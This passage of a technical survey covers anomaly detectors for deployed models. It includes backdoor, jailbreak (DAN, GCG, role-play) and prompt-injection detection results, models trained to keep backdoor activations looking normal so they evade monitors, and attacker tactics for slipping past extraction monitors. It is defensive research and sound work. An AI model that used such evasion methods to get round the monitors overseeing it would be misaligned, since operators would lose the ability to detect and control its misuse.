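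These averages leave out two of the 56 combinations, one on Llama-3 and one on Qwen2.5-14B, in which about 77% of triggered prompts got through. The researchers excluded them because both models had started to misbehave on clean prompts too. Including them raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%. Excluding them is reasonable for a test of dormant backdoors, but the two cases show that the score can fail badly when the baseline already contains the behaviour.

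The other two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injection, don't require tampering with the model. The jailbreaks included "DAN" prompts, which tell the model to play an AI without rules; prompts that use a gentler form of role-play; and GCG, which appends a computer-generated string of gibberish to a harmful request. *Prompt injection* hides instructions in material that the model has to process, such as the email above. The table gives the percentage of prompts flagged.

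| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN jailbreaks | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GCG jailbreaks | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99 | 99 |
| Gentler role-play | 62 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Harmful requests with no jailbreak | 27 | 65 | 61 | 92 |
| *Benign prompts in the jailbreak tests* | 13 | 16.5 | 17 | 22 |
| Text instructions in emails or code questions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
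| Malicious code in emails | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Malicious code in code questions | 43 | 88 | 91 | 100 |
| *Benign prompts in the injection tests* | 15–17 | 13–14 | 14 | 15–19 |

The injection results don't merely reflect longer prompts. Among the text instructions, the ones that added more text raised the score less.

In the backdoor tests, the false positive rates averaged between 12.5% and 15.7%, depending on the model, well above the 10% target and far too high for a busy service to act on each flagged query. The researchers attribute this to random variation in a sample of 200, but random variation should also push some of the averages below 10%, and all of them are above it. The leave-one-out step may be part of the reason. As the researchers describe it, they refit only the matrix in step 4, so the omitted example still contributes to the averages and standard deviations in steps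 2 and 3 and probably looks a little too normal.

None of these tests involved model extraction. A request to summarise an encyclopedia paragraph contains no gibberish or conflicting instructions, so there is little reason to expect an unusual jump between layers. The method would probably give most extraction queries of this kind an ordinary score.

### How much labels would add

The researchers also ran a supervised detector, LLMScan, on the jailbreak tests. It scored an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every attack and every model. Fingerprinting's AUROC was lower by an average of 0.16 on Llama-3, 0.09 on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.06 on Gemma-2 and 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B.

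The gap was widest for harmful requests without a jailbreak. On Llama-3, LLMScan scored 0.986 on these and fingerprinting scored 0.647. The model's internal activity clearly differs between harmful and harmless requests, but an unsupervised score based on distance from the average gives that difference no more weight than the many differences that don't matter.

Labels helped less with unfamiliar attacks. The researchers trained classifiers on Llama-3's layer scores, each time leaving one kind of backdoor out of the training data. With the best classifier, 5.6% of triggered prompts still worked, compared with 9.4% for the unsupervised score.

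LLMScan also needs much more compute, because it runs the model 65 to 113 times for each prompt. On Qwen2.5-14B this took 4.7 seconds per prompt on an A100 graphics processor. Fingerprinting slowed the model by less than 0.1%.

### Distances to typical examples: FDINet

*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a score designed specifically to detect extraction. The detector protects image classifiers and compares each query with particular training images instead of with an average.

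For each class, the operator picks a number of training images that the model classifies with high confidence. These are the *anchors*. When a query arrives, the model assigns it a class, say "airplane". The detector then measures the straight-line distance between the query's activations and those of each airplane anchor, at five layers:

I = ‖F_ℓ(x) − F_ℓ(anchor)‖

where F_ℓ(x) stands for the activations at layer ℓ. Yao and colleagues call this distance the *feature distortion index*. With 100 anchors per class, every query produces 500 of these distances. A picture of something else that the model happens to label "airplane" should lie far from the anchors at one or more of the layers.

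Up to this point, the method needs only benign data. The last step is to train a small neural network to classify queries as benign or malicious from their lists of distances. The training images serve as the benign examples, and images from another dataset serve as the malicious ones. The detector is not fully unsupervised, because what it treats as an attack depends on the choice of that other dataset.

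The choice of stand-in attack images may have helped the detector in the tests. In three of the four image tasks, they came from the same public collection that two of the simulated attackers used, though the individual images were different. A company that guessed the attacker's source wrongly might do worse. But the detector also flagged at least 97% of attacks that used computer-generated images from 50 queries, even though the stand-in data didn't include such images.

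Yao and colleagues judge queries in batches because, as they point out, one query carries too little information to identify a malicious client. The score for a batch is the share of its queries that the network labels malicious. With batches of 50, they detected between 80% and 100% of attack batches, depending on the attack and the task, and wrongly flagged at most 4.1% of benign ones. With batches of 500, they had no false positives. The earlier monitor PRADA caught nothing at 50 queries. At 500 it caught nearly all the attacks that make small changes to real images, but at most 39% of the others. (They also compare the distances from different accounts to look for attackers who work together.)

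The lowest detection rates at 50 queries were 80% and 82%. Both came on a task where some of the attacker's natural images overlapped with the model's training data, and such images stay close to the anchors.

Yao and colleagues tested only image models, though they expect the method to transfer to language models. A language model that answers open-ended questions doesn't assign its inputs to classes, so an operator would first have to sort the baseline into groups, perhaps by topic or task, and pick anchors from each.

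### When harmful processing looks normal

An adversary can sometimes make the activations from harmful processing resemble normal ones, which defeats any score that relies on activations alone. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) address this with a score that doesn't measure activations.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* means trying to detect when a model has reached its answer through an unusual internal process, even if the answer looks fine. For example, a classifier might label a picture "airplane" because the picture shows wings, or because someone has trained it to give that label to any picture with a checkerboard pattern.

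Keenan and colleagues score how well trusted examples explain the model's behaviour on a new query. They change the model's weights slightly, many times over, and record what happens to the model's answers. If a query relies on the same machinery as the trusted examples, a change that damages one should damage the other. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of trusted examples, on which the model is known to work normally.
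2. Produce many slightly altered copies of the model, by taking small, partly random training steps that stay close to the original weights.
3. For each copy, measure the *loss* on the new query and on every trusted example. The loss is a number that rises as the copy becomes less likely to give the original model's answer.
4. Calculate the correlation between the query's losses and each trusted example's losses, and average the results. A low average means that the trusted examples don't explain the query.

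Suppose there are only five altered copies, and a trusted example has losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4. A benign query has losses of 0.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The two lists go up and down together, with a correlation of 0.97. A query with a backdoor trigger has losses of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and its correlation with the trusted example is only 0.10.

This difference is expected in theory, because a backdoor has to leave the model's normal behaviour intact to go unnoticed. It should therefore depend mostly on combinations of weights that can change without much effect on normal answers. Keenan and colleagues checked this on a toy network with about 12,500 weights. They ranked the directions in which the weights can change by how much each matters for normal behaviour. The top 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity of clean inputs, while it took the top 1,605 to account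 for the same share for backdoored inputs. They caution that larger models may differ.

### Results and cost of functional attribution

In the tests on language models, a trigger made the model reply with a fixed hostile phrase. Keenan and colleagues compared their score with four that use activations, including the Mahalanobis distance. The table gives AUROC on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation scores | Functional attribution |
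|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt, after full training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography that describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A tag, in a model trained to keep its activations looking normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The bottom row directly addresses the imitation problem. The result is strong, but the researchers trained the model in that row to evade a Mahalanobis detector rather than functional attribution, so the test leaves open how the method would fare against an adversary who targeted it. The triggered answers were also always the same phrase, which a simple check of the model's output would catch. Harmful answers that read like ordinary ones would be a harder test.

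The image tests come closer to this, because a backdoored classifier returns an ordinary label. Keenan and colleagues scored defences on a scale where 0.5 means the defence achieves nothing and 1 means it stops every attack without harming normal use. Their best method for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. The lead was smaller, 0.63 to 0.59, when the attacker had tampered with only 0.1% of the training data.

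The trusted set can be small and slightly contaminated. On one image task, 50 trusted examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. In a separate check, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger the method was supposed to detect.

The main obstacle is computing time. Scoring one query took 12 seconds on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, using an H100 graphics processor and 1,000 altered copies. The activation scores took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, an account's 50,000 queries would occupy one processor for 15 days. In the image tests, about 250 copies did nearly as well as the full number, so using fewer copies could save time. Even so, Keenan and colleagues suggest using their method as a second check, after a fast activation monitor with a low threshold has picked out the suspicious queries.

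Even the second check may not help much against extraction. An attacker who asks the model to summarise a paragraph wants a normal summary, and the trusted examples should explain that behaviour. The method also has no clear advantage at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Keenan and colleagues tested it on images from outside a classifier's field, and their one-at-a-time score did slightly worse than a simpler method based on the distance to the nearest familiar examples.

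### What a high score means

A high score means the model processed the query in a way that was rare in the baseline. Possible causes include an attack and harmless but unfamiliar input.

In the injection tests, scores depended heavily on the setting. All four models produced high scores for malicious code in an email, where any code is out of place. In programming questions, fingerprinting missed more than half of the malicious code on Llama-3. In one of these cases the malicious version scored 3.65, lower than the clean version's 4.24. A customer who pastes a harmless error message into an email assistant might well get a higher score than an attacker who hides a dangerous command among other code. For the same reason, a baseline of general instructions didn't transfer to emails or programming questions, and the researchers had to record a new one for each.

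A low score doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. The fingerprinting researchers gave three models 817 ordinary questions that invite common misconceptions, and the models got most of them wrong. The score was little or no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.58.

Comparing high-scoring queries with each other can help sort them by cause. Keenan and colleagues ran clean, backdoored, adversarial and out-of-field images through one classifier and correlated the losses of every pair. The different kinds of image formed largely separate groups. These groups are unlabeled, so a person still has to read some of the queries in a group to find out whether they come from an attacker or from a customer with an unusual task.

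## Testing a whole stream against the baseline

Testing a whole window of queries can catch an attacker whose individual queries get ordinary anomaly scores, as long as those queries differ at least slightly from benign traffic on average.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose benign queries have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and attack queries have an average score of 1 with the same spread. A threshold that flags 1% of benign queries then catches only 9% of attack queries.

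Suppose the operator averages the scores over a window of n queries. If the scores are independent, the standard deviation of this average is 1/√n, so random variation shrinks as the window grows. If attack queries make up a share ρ of the window and score δ higher than benign ones on average, they raise the window's average by ρδ, whatever the window's size. With δ = 1 and ρ = 10%, the average rises by 0.1.

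A threshold of 2.33/√n flags 1% of benign windows. To catch 95% of attack windows, their average has to lie another 1.64/√n above the threshold:

ρδ = (2.33 + 1.64) / √n, so n = (3.97 / ρδ)²

At a 10% attack share the operator needs about 1,580 queries, and at 5% about 6,310.

| Attack share of the window | Queries needed | Attack queries among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 16 |
| 25% | 252 | 63 |
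| 10% | 1,580 | 158 |
| 5% | 6,310 | 315 |
| 1% | 157,700 | 1,577 |

Halving the attack's share of the traffic quadruples the window but only doubles the number of answers the attacker collects before the alarm. On these figures, diluting the attack is a poor way to hide it. An attacker who wants 50,000 answers and keeps attack queries to 1% of the traffic has to send five million queries in total, and the monitor needs only the first 157,700 to detect the attack.

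The weak point is the assumption that scores are independent. Queries from one account resemble each other, because one person or one program writes them. If every pair of scores in a window has a correlation r, the variance of the average is

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

which never falls below r. With r = 0.01, the standard deviation of the average never falls below 0.1, which is as large as the shift from a 10% attack share. The detection rate then stays below about 10% however many queries the operator collects. An account that sends only attack queries would still stand out.

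Even a correlation of 0.01 matters. It arises when customers' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a law firm whose ordinary questions score 0.1 above the general average looks exactly like a customer with 10% attack queries.

Real traffic probably has correlations of this kind. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that prompts differ significantly between user groups and regions and change over time. Xie (2026) writes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users adapt their prompts to earlier answers, so each query depends on the ones before it. The window sizes in the table are therefore a best case. An operator should measure how much window averages vary between real benign accounts instead of calculating this from the spread of single queries.

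### Pooling scores from internal layers

*When Not to Classify* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2018) describes an early detector of this kind, which uses the protected model's internals. The detector is meant to protect a handwritten-digit classifier from an attacker who starts with 150 real images. The attacker trains a substitute model on the classifier's outputs, alters each image slightly in a direction chosen using the substitute, sends the altered images to the classifier and trains again. Five rounds produce 4,650 queries.

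Their detector records the activations of three layers, including the second-to-last, and uses the training images to model what is normal for each digit. It then compares the digit the classifier chose with the digit the activations resemble. For example, an image gets a high score if the classifier labels it 8 but its activations look more like those of a 3.

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of pooling the scores in a batch. Averaging them worked better as batches grew, but its AUROC levelled off at about 0.95. Taking the highest score was slightly worse. The best method, whose AUROC came closer to 1, split the batch into groups of five and flagged the whole batch if any group exceeded the threshold.

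Flagging a batch when any one of its groups is flagged makes false alarms more likely, because each group is another chance for one. A batch of 50 has ten groups, and if each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the batch has a chance of nearly 10%, so the threshold for each group has to be stricter.

The tests also started late in the attack, at the fourth training stage, when the substitute was already 69% accurate and 80% of the evasion attacks built with it succeeded.

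### PRADA: distances between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, did without the internals. Their monitor uses only the queries and the class that the model assigns to each one:

1. When a query arrives, measure its distance to the closest earlier query from the same account and class. (To save memory, PRADA compares it with a selection of the earlier queries.)
2. Add this distance to a list.
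3. Once the list has more than 100 entries, drop the extreme ones and calculate the Shapiro–Wilk statistic. This is a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 when the values follow a normal distribution.
4. Raise an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold, and repeat the test after every new query.

The distances between ordinary images roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who creates each image by changing an older one by a fixed amount produces many nearly identical distances, which show up as a spike.

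On handwritten digits, PRADA took 120 queries to detect the kind of attack that Wang and colleagues studied. That was 20 queries after the attacker switched from real images to altered ones, and there were no false positives. On traffic signs, it took 430 queries. It took more than 5,000 queries to detect another attack, because the attacker began with random images.

PRADA needs no record of normal activations, but it needs a threshold that suits the customers. A car driving towards a road sign sends 30 similar pictures in a row, and the distances between them don't follow a bell curve, just as in an attack. The only threshold that caught all four attacks on traffic signs gave a false positive rate of 0.1%, but this figure leaves out the road-sign sequences, which set off many false alarms.

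An attacker who knows the threshold can also pad the stream with useless queries to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten times as many queries as the attack itself, and they found the padding queries hard to make in practice.

The larger problem is that PRADA detects only a particular way of making queries. If the attacker sends unaltered photographs from a public collection, the distances between them can look natural even when the photographs have nothing to do with the model's task. Detecting this attack requires comparing the account's queries with the traffic the model normally receives.

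### Maximum mean discrepancy and VarDetect

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a way to compare two sets of queries without labelling any single query as strange. It starts from a *kernel* k, a formula for how similar two items are. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where x and y are the lists of numbers that represent the two queries. Identical queries have a similarity of 1 and distant ones a similarity near 0, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For m baseline queries x and n window queries y, the usual estimate is

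MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out each query's similarity to itself. In words, it is the average similarity within the baseline, plus the average similarity within the window, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If the sets come from the same source, the result is close to zero.

Suppose half of the baseline queries are about medicine and half about programming. Two queries on the same topic have a similarity of 0.8, and two on different topics have a similarity of 0.2. The average similarity within the baseline is then 0.5.

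An account now sends only medical questions. The average similarity within its window is 0.8, and between window and baseline it is 0.5. This gives

MMD² = 0.5 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3

although every question in the window would look normal on its own. A window with the usual half-and-half mix scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

If the medical questions make up only 10% of a window and the rest is ordinary traffic, MMD² falls to 0.003, a hundredth of its value for a pure attack. MMD² shrinks with the square of the attack share, so at 5% it is 400 times smaller than for a pure attack. As that share falls, MMD² soon becomes smaller than the chance differences between two benign windows.

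*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes VarDetect, a monitor for image classifiers built around this measure. VarDetect uses a separate neural network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each image to 32 numbers, and doesn't use the protected model's activations. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the model's own training images and on noisy copies of them, so that clean and noisy images ended up in different regions. They used no attack data in the training. After each new query, VarDetect computes the MMD between the user's last 100 queries and the training images.

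The researchers tested the method on classifiers of clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. With a single threshold, it caught attackers who sent noise, slightly altered real images or unrelated photographs. It let benign users through, even those who sent kinds of clothing or traffic sign missing from the training data. Attackers who sent unrelated photographs were the hardest to catch.

These conditions are favourable because a traffic-sign classifier has a narrow purpose, so a photograph of a dog clearly doesn't belong. A general-purpose language model has no comparable boundary between inputs that belong and inputs that don't.

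### The Fréchet distance

The *Fréchet distance* also compares two sets, but it reduces each of them to its averages and its covariance matrix. The squared distance is

d² = ‖μ_r − μ_a‖² + tr[Σ_r + Σ_a − 2(Σ_rΣ_a)^½]

where μ_r and Σ_r describe the baseline, μ_a and Σ_a describe the account's window, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single unit, this simplifies to

d² = (μ_r − μ_a)² + (σ_r − σ_a)²

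where the σs are standard deviations. Suppose a unit averages 10 over the baseline with a standard deviation of 2, while an account's queries give an average of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Then d² = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and most of it comes from the spread. An attacker who uses one template for every query might produce activations that are normal on average but unusually uniform, and a comparison of averages would miss this.

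Changes in correlation also contribute to d². If two units normally have a correlation of 0.9 but are uncorrelated in the window, d² is 0.61 in z-score units, even though each unit looks normal on its own.

Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the formula doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix, so an operator can use it with a few dozen queries. With so few, even benign windows are some distance from the baseline, so the operator has to compare the result with those for benign windows of the same size.

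A single overall comparison also gives a large distance for harmless customers with narrow interests. Suppose the baseline queries are split evenly between two classes, and a unit's activation averages 0 on the first class and 10 on the second, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. Over the whole baseline, the activation averages 5 with a standard deviation of 5.1. A harmless customer who sends only queries of the second class has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so d² = 25 + 16.8 = 41.8.

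The *class-conditioned* Fréchet distance compares each group of queries with the baseline for its own class. For this customer it is 0. An account whose queries fall into the same class but activate the unit at 12 would have a d² of 4.

### D-ADD

*Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the class-conditioned distance to protect image classifiers. Its system, D-ADD, uses the internal features that the protected model passes to its final classification step.

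For each class, the operator stores the average and covariance of these features over the training images. D-ADD keeps a sliding window of each account's latest queries, groups them by predicted class, and calculates d² for each class that occurs. The account's score is the average of these values, weighted by the number of queries in each class. When the score exceeds the threshold, the model returns a random label, which spoils the attacker's training data without revealing that the account has been flagged.

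With a threshold that flagged 5% of benign queries, D-ADD needed windows of 8 to 32 queries to catch every attack query on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, the model sorted images of everyday objects and animals into 100 classes, and the attacker sent images from a similar collection. D-ADD missed 11% of those attack queries even with a window of 256. On the same tasks and at the same false positive rate, PRADA missed between 18% and 96% of attack queries, and a simple check of the model's confidence on each query missed between 5% and 91%.

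The results also held up when benign users' images differed from the training data. With a window of 16, D-ADD missed 8% to 14% of attack queries when these users sent digits from another source, sometimes only three of the ten digits. A version without classes did badly on users who sent only a few kinds of image.

*D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended version that first moves each query's features towards the centres of the classes to which the model assigns high probability. Benign images that differ slightly from the baseline move closer to it, while images that fit no class barely move. This cut the share of missed queries to 2–6% on the digits. On the 100-class model, the extended version missed 5% with a window of only 32. But when benign users sent photographs of animals and vehicles from another source, the extension raised the share of missed queries from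 1–2% to 3–6%.

On a ten-class task, the random labels reduced the accuracy of an attacker's copy from 87% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. The protected models lost at most 0.09 percentage points of accuracy.

All this assumes, as Mei and colleagues openly state, that benign queries resemble the training data more than attack queries do. They argue that an attacker with plenty of suitable images would have no need to steal the model. This makes sense for a classifier with private training data, but it is much less convincing for a language model, whose training data may resemble an attacker's public text more than it resembles customers' queries.

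### The same distance in a patent

The security company HiddenLayer received US patent 12328331, *Detection of privacy attacks on machine learning models*, in June 2025. The patented method uses the Fréchet distance to compare incoming activations from one or more hidden layers with recorded ones. It calculates both an overall and a class-conditioned distance, and treats queries as suspicious only if both are high. A low overall distance indicates a varied set of normal queries, while a low class-conditioned distance indicates many similar but normal queries, such as frames from a surveillance camera.

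For language models, the inventors also propose using function names as query classes, since many chatbots answer a request by calling a function, such as one that looks up the weather. This could work for a customer-service bot with a fixed list of functions, but it offers little for open-ended requests, which may not call any function.

The patent shows that a security company considered this method worth protecting, but it isn't evidence that the method detects model extraction. Patent offices don't test how well a design performs, and the passage that mentions empirical results gives no detection rates. The method is intended to detect privacy attacks rather than model extraction.

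### Testing text queries from language-model traffic

The most relevant results for language models come from Liu and colleagues, who tested MMD on 14 pairs of attack and benign query sets in June 2026. The attacks used medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and Wikipedia text, and the benign sets included film reviews, news articles and real chatbot conversations about medicine.

For each pair, they put 80% of the benign queries into a reference pool and kept the rest for testing. No simple formula gives the right MMD threshold for a limited sample, so they compared 1,000 pairs of benign windows and used the 95th percentile as the threshold. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) describes the same problem. Each new window's score is its average MMD² against 20 windows from the reference pool.

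They adapted six other detectors to the same data. The table gives the percentage of windows of 1,500 queries that each one flagged.

| Method | What it measures | Benign | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | All attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Difference between the two sets | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis | Average distance from the benign centre | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100 |
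| SEAT | Share of query pairs that are very similar | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100 |
| DATE | How odd the wording is to a model trained on benign text | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 86.1 | 99.3 |
| Pseudo-class energy | Closeness to clusters of benign queries | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| CAP | How widely the queries spread | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 95.4 |
| PRADA | Distances between neighbouring queries | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

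The Mahalanobis distance caught more windows than MMD at a 5% attack share, but it also flagged one benign window in seven. Lowering MMD's threshold can give a better tradeoff. On five of the pairs, moving the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised MMD's detection rate at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, while its false positive rate rose only from 0% to 1.6%.

A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of benign windows, but it flagged only 0.3%. This is probably because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while each new window's score is an average over 20, which varies less. When Liu and colleagues used only one comparison per window, the false positive rate was 5.3%.

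Window size mattered about as much as the pooling calculation suggests. On the same five pairs, when attacks made up 10% of the queries, the detection rate was 4.8% with windows of 100 queries and 93.6% with windows of 1,500.

The direction of the difference also varied. Liu and colleagues first flagged windows only when a detector's score moved in the direction its designers expected. They then flagged windows when it moved in either direction. This change raised SEAT's average detection rate across all attack shares from 34% to 78%. SEAT looks for queries that are too similar to each other, but some extraction traffic is evidently less repetitive than benign traffic. An operator who averages anomaly scores should also look into windows with unusually low averages.

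These results probably overstate how well MMD would work on a busy general-purpose service. In many of the pairs, the benign queries all came from one dataset, such as film reviews, and the attacker's text came from Wikipedia. Telling these apart is easier than finding an attacker among customers who ask about many different topics. The benign test windows also came from the same dataset as the baseline, so the 0.3% figure doesn't cover a legitimate customer with an unusual task. However, the pair with real chatbot conversations was among the easier ones.

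Other attacks may give different results too, since *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) found that the effectiveness of defences varies from attack to attack. The method also needs a baseline largely free of attack queries.

Liu and colleagues tested one attacker who knew about the detector and chose queries that lowered the MMD. Detection fell from 84% to 70% at a 5% attack share, but stayed at 100% at shares of 10% or more. The accuracy of the attacker's copy also fell, from 76% to 67%.

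### Replacing the text encoder with the model's own activations

Liu and colleagues obtained all their results with a separate sentence encoder, not the protected model. An operator using the protected model's activations instead would change several parts of the procedure and keep the rest.

The operator would first choose a layer and a way to combine the tokens, then record the resulting hidden state for every baseline query and every new one. With 4,096 values per hidden state, a window of 1,500 queries takes about 12 megabytes. The operator would then rescale the values, since a few large ones could dominate the distances in the kernel. Hidden states, unlike the outputs of sentence encoders, aren't trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Finally, the operator would choose σ and the alarm threshold again from benign windows, and repeat the whole process after every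 model update.

No one appears to have published a test of this on language-model query streams. The closest work uses similar statistics to detect hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) applies MMD to features that represent how a model generates its answers. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compares the hidden states of a prompt's tokens with those of the response. Its test pools both sets and counts how many prompt tokens have another prompt token as their nearest neighbour. The test was designed for sets of very different sizes, which would suit a large baseline and a small window. But both methods examine individual answers rather than patterns across thousands of queries.

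The experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could send Liu and colleagues' 14 pairs through an open model and replace each text embedding with a hidden state, leaving everything else unchanged. The results at attack shares of 5% and below would be the most informative, because the choice of representation clearly matters at 5%, where detection varied between 52% and 72% depending on which of five sentence encoders Liu and colleagues used.

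Xie recommends building monitors on the observable record of prompts and responses, with internal representations as an optional refinement, because these representations are specific to one model and often unavailable. A company that runs its own model can access them, but starting with the text still seems sensible until someone shows that monitoring activations catches attacks that monitoring text misses.

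### Sequential tests

With fixed windows, the operator has to choose the window size before knowing how strong the attack will be. A large window delays the alarm for a blatant attack, and a small one misses a diluted attack. Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. An operator who tests 50 windows from a harmless customer at a 1% false positive rate has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

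*Sequential tests* update a running total after each query or window and raise an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The best-known one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. *SafeDream* (2026) uses it to add up weak signs of a jailbreak over the turns of a conversation. The rule is

G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + s_t − κ)

where s_t is the latest score and κ is an allowance that the test subtracts each time. In *SafeDream*, κ is the average benign score. A slightly higher value keeps the total near zero in normal traffic.

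Suppose an account's weekly z-scores are 0.3, −0.4, 1.2, 0.9, 1.6, 1.1 and 1.4, with κ = 0.5 and an alarm at 3. The total goes 0, 0, 0.7, 1.1, 2.2, 2.8, 3.7, so the alarm comes in the seventh week, although no single week is remarkable. Because the total can't fall below zero, an attacker can't use a long quiet period to offset high scores later.

The false positive rate of a single test is a poor measure of a monitor that runs indefinitely. Statisticians instead use the *average run length*, the average number of observations before a false alarm, and weigh it against the delay in detecting a real change. CUSUM gives the shortest worst-case delay for a given average run length, but only under strict conditions. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) notes that this guarantee doesn't hold when the score is a rule of thumb and the observations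 depend on each other. Activation scores from one customer's queries have both problems.

CUSUM also needs a score that the operator has chosen in advance, and nobody knows in advance how the next attacker's queries will differ from benign ones. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the score change as evidence comes in. They treat monitoring as a betting game:

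1. Before each query arrives, the monitor uses the earlier queries to choose a function f that should give higher values if the traffic has changed. It might be a classifier that has learned to separate recent queries from older ones.
2. When the query arrives, the return r is the value of f for this query minus its average over a fixed set of benign examples.
3. The monitor updates its wealth M, which starts at zero, with M_t = (1 + M_(t−1))(1 + λr), where λ is the size of the bet. The added 1 is a new stake at each step, in case the change has only just happened.
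4. It raises an alarm when M reaches a chosen limit, such as 10,000.

If the traffic hasn't changed, r averages zero, and no choice of f can be expected to make money. With a limit of 10,000, the average run length is therefore at least 10,000 queries. Strictly, this guarantee holds only as the set of benign examples becomes very large, but 30 examples were enough to control false alarms well in the experiments.

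If the traffic has changed and f captures the change, the wealth grows exponentially. With λ = 0.5 and a steady return of 0.2, it grows by at least 10% per query and reaches 10,000 after 72 queries. Real returns fluctuate, so the alarm would take longer.

Zhou and colleagues tested adaptive monitors on three real streams of text and images, one of them from an AI system that writes clinical notes. The adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same false alarm rate. None of these streams contained extraction attacks. Liu and colleagues mention that their own detector could accumulate evidence across windows, but they didn't test this.

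A sequential test also accumulates evidence from harmless differences. If a law firm's queries differ permanently from the baseline, the monitor's wealth will grow as it would for an attacker, though perhaps more slowly, and will eventually trigger an alarm. The operator can avoid this by comparing each account with its own earlier queries, but an account that has sent extraction queries from its first day would then look normal.

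## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid

An operator can set an alarm threshold from benign traffic alone, but the threshold is only valid for similar traffic. It is unreliable if customers change what they ask about, if the records used to set it contain attack queries, or if the operator updates the model.

### Splitting the traffic by time

Suppose an operator has a year of recorded traffic that it presumes benign. It can use the year like this:

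1. Build the baseline from the first 26 weeks.
2. Score windows from the next 13 weeks against that baseline, and set the threshold at a chosen percentile of these scores.
3. Score windows from the last 13 weeks, and count how many exceed the threshold. Their share is an estimate of the false positive rate.

The percentile depends on how many alarms people have time to review. A team that can review 20 of its 10,000 accounts a week can tolerate a false positive rate of 0.2%, so it would choose the 99.8th percentile.

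Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe a standard way to turn the second group of scores into a decision. For each new window, the operator calculates a *conformal p-value*:

p = (1 + number of the n benign scores that are at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If the second group has 999 windows and four of them score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. An operator who raises an alarm whenever p is 1% or less will flag at most 1% of benign windows on average. This holds for any scoring method if the old and new windows are independent samples from the same source. With n benign windows in the second group, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% false positive rate requires at least 99 windows and a 0.2% rate requires at least 499.

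A random split would put queries from the same week into all three groups. The third group would then look like the first even if customers' habits were changing quickly, so the measured false positive rate would be too low.

### Why the baseline needs separate data for its threshold

Setting the threshold from the scores of the baseline's own queries saves data but makes the threshold too low, because a baseline always lies closer to the queries used to build it than to new ones.

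Suppose four benign queries activate a unit at 8, 9, 11 and 12. The average activation is 10, which is 2 below that of the last query. If the operator leaves that query out, the average falls to 9.33 and the difference grows to 2.67.

The effect is much larger with many values, because the estimated covariance matrix also fits the peculiarities of the examples. For 32 normally distributed values and 200 examples, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 31.8 for the examples themselves and 38.6 for new benign queries. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the examples' own scores would flag roughly 13% of new benign queries instead of the intended 1%.

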